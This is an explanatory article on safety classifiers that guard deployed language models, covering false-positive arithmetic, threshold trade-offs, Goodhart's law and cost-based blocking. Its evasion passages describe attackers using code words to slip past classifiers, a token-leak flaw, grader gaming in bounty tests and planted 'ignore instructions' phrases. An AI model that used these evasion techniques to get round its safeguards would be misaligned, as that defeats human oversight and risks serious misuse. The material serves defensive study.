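# Safety classifiers on deployed AI models: false positives, missed harm and Goodhart's law

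## How a classifier guards a model and how its mistakes are counted

A safety classifier is an automated system that reads what people ask an AI model, what the model answers, or both, and stops or redirects exchanges that look dangerous. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these classifiers alongside the model as separate and usually much smaller programs. They do so mainly to limit misuse, because a model that can help a chemist or a security engineer with difficult work can also help someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers.

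Classifiers let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explained that it had expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but accepted it because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. In the week of the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

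When a developer makes a given classifier stricter, it also blocks more people who meant no harm. Developers, users and governments disagree about how strict it should be. Their disagreement is hard to settle partly because a figure that a company uses to tune its classifier may stop tracking the harm it stands for. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it or use it as a target.

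### One request, from prompt to answer

When a researcher at a vaccine laboratory asks Claude Fable 5 about growing a weakened virus in cell culture, a classifier checks the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and memory from earlier conversations. Text the researcher never typed can therefore trigger a block.

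The classifier gives each exchange a score that estimates how likely it is to be harmful. The system acts when the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen. If the request scores below the threshold, the model begins to answer and the system begins checking the output.

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users usually see each token as it arrives, so the output classifier has to check an answer before it is complete. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a classifier that gives a new score at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold, so a single high score is enough to stop a long, innocent answer. The software around the classifier can also fail. During a test in which Anthropic paid people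 to attack an early version, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

That early design had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Attackers had learned to make the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, and such an answer looks harmless to a classifier that can't see the request.

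Most exchanges pass every check and end in an ordinary answer. Developers can block, log, route or escalate the rest, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a classifier with publicly released weights. When the classifier refuses on Claude, the customer's software receives a normal response labelled "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The refusal can come before the model has written anything or partway through an answer, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text.

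The vaccine researcher's request would more likely trigger a fallback, in which the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Requests to Fable in fields such as virology often fall back to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. Requests about offensive hacking go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Companies that build on Claude through its programming interface have to set up fallback themselves. The substitute model has its own safeguards, and if every model in the chain declines, the user gets a refusal.

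A flag can also lead to action against the account it came from. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in its developer documentation that it may first delay answers to a suspicious user until extra checks finish. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. It can also block a single user of another developer's product, using an identifier that the product attaches to each request. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistake at this stage harms a legitimate user far more than one withheld answer would.

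### Refusals that come from the model itself

Developers also train the model to turn down some requests, so the vaccine researcher could pass the input check and still get a polite refusal from the model. The model generates that refusal the same way it generates any other text, with no threshold on a separate score. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal carries the "refusal" label, while a refusal by the model arrives as a standard text response.

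A developer can fix a classifier's error by moving a threshold or retraining a small system, but fixing an error in what the model itself refuses requires changing the large model's training. The layers can also improve separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection as different layers of protection for its GPT-6 Astra model. It reports that, from training alone, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving disallowed hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

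Users can find it hard to tell a classifier block from a model refusal. Researchers call it over-refusal when either the classifier or the model turns down a harmless request, so an over-refusal rate may be of little use for judging the classifier. Even developers' documents have been unclear about the difference. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, called classifier blocks distinct from model refusals but wrote that both carry the "refusal" label, with the category showing which classifier fired.

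### Four outcomes and a threshold

A classifier's decision on a request has four possible outcomes. Stopping a harmful request is a true positive, and stopping a legitimate one is a false positive. Letting a legitimate request through is a true negative, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative, or missed request. Redirecting a request to a fallback model also counts as a positive here, because the user did not get the model they asked for.

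Three rates summarise these counts, and they have different denominators:

- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier stops.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

A classifier can have a very low false-positive rate and very low precision at the same time, for reasons that come down to arithmetic.

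All of these rates depend on someone first sorting the requests into harmful and legitimate, and that sorting is less exact than the decimals make it look. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard classifier, found that a notable portion of the classifier's false positives were prompts that the test set labelled safe but that a reasonable person might well have flagged. Others were clear mistakes, such as flags on questions about family gatherings or romantic interest.

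Changing the threshold trades false positives against missed harm. If the developer lowers it, the classifier flags more requests of every kind, so it misses less harm but blocks more legitimate users. Raising the threshold has the opposite effects. At the lowest threshold, the classifier blocks every request, which gives a miss rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%. At the highest, it blocks nothing, and the two rates are reversed.

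The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful requests caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It climbs from the point where the classifier blocks nothing to the point where it blocks everything. A useful classifier's curve rises steeply at the start, because the classifier catches much of the harm before it blocks many legitimate requests.

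A made-up example illustrates the trade-off. The scores of legitimate requests form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful requests form another of the same width, higher up the scale. The centres of the two curves are three standard deviations apart for a weaker classifier and four apart for a stronger one (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a bell curve's width).

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed, weaker classifier | Harmful requests missed, stronger classifier |
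|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 25% | 4.7% |
| 0.38% | 37% | 9.2% |
| 0.05% | 61% | 24% |

Moving down a column shows the effect of raising the threshold. The weaker classifier can cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.05%, but it then misses about seven times as much harm. Moving across a row shows the effect of building a better classifier, which misses less harm at every false-positive rate. The table illustrates only the general tradeoff, because real scores may not follow bell curves and attackers try to make their inputs score low.

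A classifier's pair of error rates changes with its threshold, so a fair comparison of two classifiers has to hold one rate fixed. In many of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and a chatbot, and then compared how many attacks got through.

The same reasoning applies to a model's trained refusals, even though they have no threshold to adjust. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. A model that had only become more cautious would have handled unsafe requests more safely but refused more harmless ones.

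Choosing a point on the curve means weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from missed dangerous content. Anthropic has said that it sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are likely benign, because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier can catch most of them and still have low precision. In an illustrative case, a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of the 100. The base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 1 in 100,000.

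Anthropic's researchers have published figures for two successive systems. Sharma and colleagues measured 0.38% extra refusals, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their later system flagged 0.05% of queries. Neither figure is strictly a false-positive rate, but both are adequate as one for this calculation.

| | At 0.38% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
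| Legitimate requests stopped | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| Legitimate requests let through | about 9,961,900 | about 9,994,900 |
| Precision | about 0.25% | about 1.9% |

At a false positive rate of 0.38%, the classifier flags roughly 38,095 requests, of which 95, or about one in 400, are harmful. At 0.05%, about one in 54 flagged requests is harmful, so about 98% of flags are still wrong, even though the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and allows 99.95% of legitimate ones.

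Both columns show 95 of the 100 caught, so the difference between them cannot come from moving one classifier's threshold. Only a better classifier could cut the false alarms by seven-eighths and still catch as many.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful requests caught and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is close to *b* × *d* / *f*. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would raise precision in the first column only from 0.25% to 0.26%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 for half of all flags to be right.

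In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in a computer system's logs. The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick. People tend to ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

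Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. A year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* added evidence from power stations and paper mills, suggesting that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

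The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that guards a model, but false alarms have a different effect. Axelsson's security officer has to read each alarm, so too many false ones make the detector useless. A guarding classifier blocks requests without human review, so it still stops the 95 harmful requests however low its precision falls. The false alarms instead burden the people whose harmless requests it blocks.

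Low precision becomes the kind of problem Axelsson described when a company uses flags to judge accounts. In the first column, one flag raises the chance that a request is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 400, which is still poor grounds for banning anyone. Repeated flags are stronger evidence if they are independent, but they seldom are. A virologist who sets off the classifier on Monday will set it off on Tuesday for the same innocent reason. If the flags were independent, and a user started from the same 1 in 100,000, a second flag would raise the chance to nearly 40%.

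These figures depend on the made-up base rate. If 1,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful and the classifier caught the same 95% of them, precision would be about 2.4% at the higher false-positive rate and 16% at the lower, so most flags would still be wrong in both cases.

### Dual-use requests

The calculations above treat every request as either harmful or legitimate. Many of the most important requests are hard to classify this way because they are dual-use, meaning that the same answer would serve both good and bad purposes.

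Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wanted the pathogen or the toxin rather than the medicine might send exactly the same request for help, and would have good reason to write like a pharmacologist.

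If a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker send the same words, and nothing else distinguishes them, a classifier has to give both requests the same score, however accurately it reads the text. Any threshold then blocks both or neither. Anthropic makes a similar point about computer security, where a penetration tester (someone hired to break into a system to find its weak points) does what a criminal does. The company writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It put such work in a "high-risk dual use" category, which it expected Fable 5 to block until the company had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

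Dual use also affects what counts as a false positive. In its account of the biology safeguards, Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope the company set for it, and that scope includes dual-use research biology. The system diverted the vaccine researcher's legitimate request to a weaker model. That diversion counts as a false positive in a rate based on all legitimate requests, but not under Anthropic's definition.

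## Goodhart's law and the proxies inside a guarded model

Developers cannot tune a classifier directly on harm, because any harm from an answer happens later and usually out of their sight. They tune it on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of harm. Goodhart's law, which comes from central banking, describes how proxies fail.

### From monetary targets to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of the law's origin, that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. Oil shocks and a property crash explained some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures that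 central banks had chosen as targets.

Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 conference paper, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the original, lists it as the first paper to mention Goodhart's law. The law is that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart later described this as a throwaway line based on a few observations and no deeper theory.

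Goodhart's law applies to real patterns. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gave the example of wedding rings. Their sales rise before weddings, and births follow a year or so later. A government that rationed rings to slow population growth would still fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who studied the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, quotes the sentence and reports that she was writing about examination results. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it is also a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote that patterns *tend* to collapse, and some measures remain good after they become targets.

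### The chain from harm to a published figure

A guarded model relies on a chain of proxies, each of which can leave out part of what it represents. A written policy stands in for real harm, training labels for the policy, the classifier's score for the labels, and a published error rate for how well the scores work.

Sharma and colleagues wrote their policy as a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it restricted purifying restricted chemicals and permitted explaining high-school chemistry. They also argued that a model gives a non-expert serious help only if its answers are reliable, detailed and available for most of the questions the project raises. A rule about the content of one exchange cannot test for all of these conditions, so a detailed answer may break the rule without bringing its reader close to a weapon, and a series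 of permitted answers might together provide useful help.

To turn the policy into training labels, the team used a model without safety training to write requests and answers for each category on the list. They added harmless text from contractors and used no real customer conversations for this purpose. The labels therefore reflect questions a language model generated for a chemist or a poisoner, which differ from what real people ask.

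The labels are also coarser than the decisions the classifier makes. Cunningham and colleagues labelled whole exchanges, but their classifier gives a score at every token. If two exchanges shared a harmless opening and only one later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. The researchers changed the training of one of their classifiers to give such openings very little weight.

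A classifier can match its labels for the wrong reasons. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined training that teaches models to resist instructions planted in the material they read. Phrases such as "ignore instructions" were common in the attack examples and scarce in the harmless ones, so the training rewarded models for spotting the phrase rather than judging the threat. Planted instructions also tended to come at the end of the text, and models learned to treat text there as suspicious.

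The last proxy is the published figure. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the same figure as an increase in refusals on harmless queries, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate. These are different quantities, but they are close when nearly all traffic is harmless.

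The scope of the policy affects the figure more. The system with the 0.38% figure enforced rules about chemical weapons only. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how much of it comes from the classifier's mistakes and how much from the breadth of the rules.

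An average error rate can also hide which users are affected most. Cunningham and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with a probe, a classifier that works from the guarded model's internal activity and takes very little compute. When every threshold was set to give the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe stopped attacks almost as well as the better of the ordinary classifiers, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a difference the WildChat rate does not show.

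### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and sorts these effects into four kinds.

**Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random noise. For a classifier this gives

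*S* = *H* + *N*

where *S* is a request's score, *H* is its harm and *N* is noise unrelated to the harm. Each is measured from its own mean, so a score of zero is average.

Suppose that harm *H* and noise *N* follow bell curves with equal variances, and that a request scores 4. Because *H* and *N* have identical distributions, their expected contributions to the score are equal. They add up to 4, so each is 2. In general, a request's expected harm is half its score.

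When the variances differ, the best prediction of *H* from *S* is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *H* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. The noise is unrelated to the harm, so the covariance is just var(*H*), and the variance of the score is var(*H*) + var(*N*). Therefore

expected harm = *S* × var(*H*) / (var(*H*) + var(*N*))

If the noise has a third of the harm's variance, the factor is three-quarters, and a request that scores 4 has an expected harm of 3. If the noise has three times the harm's variance, the factor is one-quarter and the expected harm is 1.

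This shrinkage reduces every score by the same factor and keeps their order, so it does not by itself change which requests the system blocks. A developer who knows the factor can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat because one can "just use Bayes" to make this correction.

The correction gets harder when the noise differs between subjects. If the factor is one-quarter for virology and three-quarters for cookery, and the average harm is the same in both, a virology request that scores 4 has less expected harm than a cookery request that scores 3. A single threshold between 3 and 4 would block only the virology request.

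Tuning produces the same effect in the published results. Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of pairs of classifiers, choosing for each pair the weights that let the fewest attacks through on their test set. Those weights will do a little better on the test set than on new attacks, because some of their advantage is luck. Luck probably contributed little to the best pair's result, since equal weights did nearly as well.

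The factor also depends on the assumption of bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They call the law "weak" when further optimisation of the proxy doesn't advance the goal and "strong" when it harms it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that as the errors' tail grows heavier than the goal's, the highest measured values increasingly come from cases with huge errors. For a classifier, this would mean that raising the threshold could make the flagged requests *less* harmful on average. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens partly to prevent a single outlying token from causing such an error.

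**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

A classifier could fail this way if its developer trained it mostly on everyday chat. Among casual users, a request with more technical detail about pathogens may well be more worrying, so the classifier would give its highest scores to the most detailed requests. But many of those come from professional laboratories, where such detail is routine. The score would then track harm well in the middle of the scale and badly at the top, which is where the system acts. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, which fits this pattern. *Embedded Agency* compares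 the extremal kind to extrapolating beyond the data, and considers it harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

In a **causal** failure, the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. Rationing wedding rings is one example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another from training language models. Longer answers are often better because they are more informative, but a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

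Suspicious words, like length, are a proxy, and safety classifiers can rely on them to detect harmful intent. A person who wants to poison someone is more likely than most to write "chlorine gas", but blocking the phrase doesn't change that person's intentions, and it also stops chemistry teachers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard classifiers on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attacks. A classifier called Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The percentages imply about 113 prompts in each group, so wrong flags rose from 2 to 12. Two other classifiers wrongly flagged none of the prompts, so the weakness is avoidable. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes an attempt to remove it by training on pairs of prompts with the same topic and similar wording but different intent.

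In **adversarial** Goodhart, someone with different goals manipulates the proxy. Anthropic offered testers bounties of up to $15,000 to attack an early classifier. The amount depended on how many of ten forbidden questions they got the model to answer. An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

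According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful testers mainly exploited the grader. They reworded questions until the questions were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that collected points through their length. Nine of the 113 reports passed the half-score mark on more than six questions, but when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model's answer, no report passed on more than five. Exploiting the grader had made the classifier look worse than it was. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of behavior a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

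A real attacker manipulates the classifier's score by making a harmful request look harmless, and has no interest in the grader. Other attackers may want the classifier to reject harmless requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studied attacks that cause this error in guard classifiers.

### Errors and choices that are not Goodhart's law

It is tempting to blame Goodhart's law whenever a classifier blocks a harmless request, but most such blocks have simpler causes.

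Some of a classifier's mistakes are ordinary errors at a fixed threshold. In the earlier example, about 98% of flags were wrong without any gaming or tuning. The classifier's score was a noisy but stable proxy for harm, so it would make mistakes at the same rate on the same traffic the next month.

Other blocks follow from a deliberate choice. The early classifier that Anthropic's paid testers attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had prioritized stopping attacks when they designed it and set its thresholds, and they called the resulting refusal rate impractically high. They reduced the rate to 1.74% under the same kind of policy by expanding the list of permitted topics, resetting the thresholds and improving the training data. Anthropic's safety margin is also a deliberate choice, and someone who objects to it is objecting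 to how the company weighs blocked users against missed harm.

Goodhart's law applies when the relationship between the measure and the harm changes because people are optimizing the measure. A classifier's ordinary errors determine the shape of its ROC curve, and choosing a threshold means picking a point on that curve. A Goodhart effect makes the measured curve differ from the real one. The developer can't detect this from the metric it has been tuning, because that metric keeps improving.

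By this standard, the regressional kind is a borderline case. A score that overstates harm by a factor of two does so before and after anyone selects on it, so no relationship has collapsed in Goodhart's sense. Manheim and Garrabrant include it because an inexact measure always diverges from its goal at the extremes. The effect becomes a practical problem when a developer tries many settings and publishes the best setting's result as if it were the only one tried.

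One way to look for proxy failure is to compare the tuned figure with one that nobody tuned. Cunningham and colleagues tuned three successive systems to a target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. On Anthropic's real traffic, the systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. The WildChat figure overstated the refusal rate by a factor of up to 2.8, but it was still a usable guide to the overall rate.

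That result points to a weakness in the analogy with central banking. Goodhart's targets failed in an economy where many people had reason to respond to policy. Most chatbot users never encounter the classifier and have no reason to change what they write, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic should stay more reliable than a monetary target did. Attackers do respond, so a miss rate measured on last year's attacks may be a poor guide to this year's rate.

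The same problem appears in economics. According to the Lucas critique, past patterns cannot predict the effects of a new policy if the policy changes how people behave. Steele calls this slightly more hopeful than Goodhart's law, because a forecast can still hold if it accounts for people's reactions. Paying testers to attack a classifier is an attempt to account for them, but Anthropic's testers were trying to satisfy a grader, and the method works only to the extent that testers and real attackers have the same goals.

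### Targets for fewer refusals and for fewer misses

Goodhart added that authorities who set a target have an incentive to show they have met it, and may change their own behaviour to claim success. This applies to developers as much as to central banks.

Suppose a company promises to halve its refusals. It could build a better classifier, raise the threshold and accept more missed harm, or change what the count includes. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal by comparing the opening of each answer with a list of standard refusal phrases. This method is easy to run and reasonable for research, but a model trained to lower that number could learn to refuse in phrases that aren't on the list. A company could also replace every refusal with a fallback to a weaker model. Its refusal count would drop to zero, but the vaccine researcher would still not get the model they asked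 for.

A fall in refusals is an equally ambiguous sign of danger. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested language models on harmful requests, first alone and then inside software that equips them for scientific work. The researchers counted the models' own refusals by keyword.

| Model and software | Type of test | Refusals | Harmful answers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone | Direct requests | 46.0% | 2.7% |
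| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | Direct requests | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Automated attack | 80% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 in ChemToolAgent | Automated attack | 6% | 60% |

Refusals fell steeply in both comparisons. The share of harmful answers stayed low with GPT-6-Luna but rose thirtyfold with GPT-5.5. Someone who saw only the refusal figures could not have told the safe change from the dangerous one.

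A target for fewer misses can go wrong just as easily. The crudest way to meet it is to flag every prompt that contains a frightening word, which catches a lot of harm but blocks many teachers, journalists and security staff. A developer could also meet the target by testing against old attacks that the classifier already detects, or by having the grader count fewer answers as harmful.

The choice of denominator also matters. Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness as the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries from testers. Their final system had one in about 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. If the testers had sent another 198,000 idle queries and found nothing, the rate would have halved, but the system would still have had the same vulnerability. The researchers also reported that the testers took about 30 hours to find the vulnerability, a measure that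 idle queries would not improve in the same way.

Developers can make gaming harder by setting targets for false positives and missed harm together. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. They allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on WildChat's longer conversations, and at most five points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. A simple word filter would probably have exceeded the OR-Bench limit. But the limits apply to averages, so a classifier could meet all of them and still refuse most of the questions a toxicologist asks at work.

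## The case for blocking generously

A developer that limits both kinds of error still has to decide how many legitimate users it will turn away to stop one dangerous request. One position is that the number should be very large. A vaccine researcher who falls back to a weaker model loses some time and gets a worse answer, while a dangerous request that the classifier misses could at worst help someone start an epidemic. If a miss can do that much more harm than a mistaken block, the developer should block many requests that are almost certainly harmless.

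### A threshold derived from costs

Decision theory makes this argument precise. Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Call the cost of blocking a legitimate request C_block and the cost of letting a harmful one through C_miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_block. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. The developer should block when blocking has the lower expected cost:

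(1 − *p*) × C_block < *p* × C_miss

Solving for *p* gives a threshold, and the developer should block any request whose probability of harm exceeds it:

p* = C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed harm is than a false positive. The last column below applies the threshold to a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, the base rate in the earlier example.

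| Cost of one miss, counted in wrongful blocks | Block when the chance of harm exceeds | Request with a 1 in 100,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Allow |
| 9 | 10% | Allow |
| 999 | 0.1% | Allow |
| 1 million | about 1 in a million | Block |

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives this threshold and points out that the best decision can be to act on the less likely possibility. A card company, for example, may be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 in customer annoyance by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns it 2% of the payment's value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The company should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $10,000 payment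 when it exceeds about 2%. By the same logic, an AI developer should set a lower threshold for blocking requests about virology than requests about cooking.

In Elkan's full version of the formula, each cost is the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one. When a blocked request goes to a weaker fallback model, C_block is how much worse the fallback's answer is for a legitimate user, and C_miss is how much more the stronger model would help a wrongdoer than the fallback does. A fallback that is good at ordinary work and poor at dangerous work therefore justifies a lower threshold than an outright refusal would.

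If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a wrongful block, low precision is no reason to switch a classifier off. In the earlier example, at a false-positive rate of 0.38%, a flagged request had about a 1 in 400 (0.25%) chance of being harmful, above the 0.1% threshold. If each wrongful block counts as one unit of harm, the wrongful blocks did roughly 38,000 units of harm and the 95 catches prevented almost 95,000.

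At a ratio of 1 to a million, the threshold is a tenth of the base rate, so an average request is ten times too risky to answer. A developer following the rule therefore blocks the whole domain by default and answers only requests that a classifier shows to be at least ten times safer than average.

To open up the domain, the developer needs a classifier that misses fewer than about one in ten harmful requests. The classifier in the example misses 5 of 100. Those 5 are among almost 10 million requests that it lets through, so each request has about a 1 in 2 million chance of being harmful, and the developer can answer them. If attackers raised the miss rate to 20%, the chance would rise to about 1 in 500,000, and the developer should go back to blocking the whole domain. A developer that has a new model and doesn't yet know its classifier's true miss rate therefore has a reason to start with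 a blanket block.

### A cost that nobody can measure

A card company can look up what fraud cost it last year, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted epidemics. The rule's result depends heavily on the figure chosen for their harm.

Suppose that a wrongful block costs a user $1 in lost time and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If one missed request in a million led to a catastrophe, the average miss would cost $1 million, and the developer should start by blocking the whole domain. If one in a billion did, the average miss would cost $1,000, and the threshold for blocking would be about 0.1%. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore choose opposite policies because they disagree about a probability that neither can measure. Elkan acknowledged in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) that many applications require estimating both the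 costs and the probabilities because neither is known.

Supporters of generous blocking can answer that every threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block, whether or not the developer writes it down. A developer that blocks only above a 10% chance of harm treats one miss as no worse than nine wrongful blocks, which is hard to defend for a question about nerve agents. This argument removes the presumption in favour of a lenient setting, but it doesn't establish which strict setting is right.

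A better answer is that wrongful blocks are easier to correct than missed harm. Users complain about wrongful blocks within days, and the developer can then loosen the classifier, but it can't recall a pathogen that someone has released with the model's help. A developer that is unsure how much harm each error does can therefore start with a strict classifier and loosen it as it learns more. If it starts with a lenient one, it may not discover the mistake until after a catastrophe.

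There is also evidence that misuse gets past existing safeguards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that gives Claude a short instruction after each of its responses to rate the safety of the conversation. On Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it gave high priority. Since June 2026, the check has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But it covers anything that may break Anthropic's usage policy, a far wider category than weapons, and detecting misuse does not measure the harm it causes.

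### Probabilities in the extreme tail

The rule also needs a well-calibrated probability. A classifier is calibrated if, among the requests it scores at 1%, about 1% are harmful. Many classifiers rank requests in roughly the right order but are not calibrated. Elkan gave the example of naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat each feature of the input as independent evidence. They tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A developer using such a classifier could tell which of two requests was more likely to be harmful, but not which score meant a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

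The mix of training examples also distorts the scores. Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so a developer may train on a set that is half harmful examples. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the probabilities when the base rate changes. If the real base rate is 1 in 100,000, a score of 50% from this classifier means a real probability of 1 in 100,000. To block requests whose real probability of harm is at least 0.1%, the developer would block at scores of about 99% and above. For a threshold of one in a million, the score would be about 9%.

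Elkan's correction assumes that training and use differ only in the proportions of harmful and harmless requests, and that each kind of request looks the same in both. This assumption often fails for safety classifiers. A language model wrote much of the training data for the early Constitutional Classifiers, and real attackers disguise their requests.

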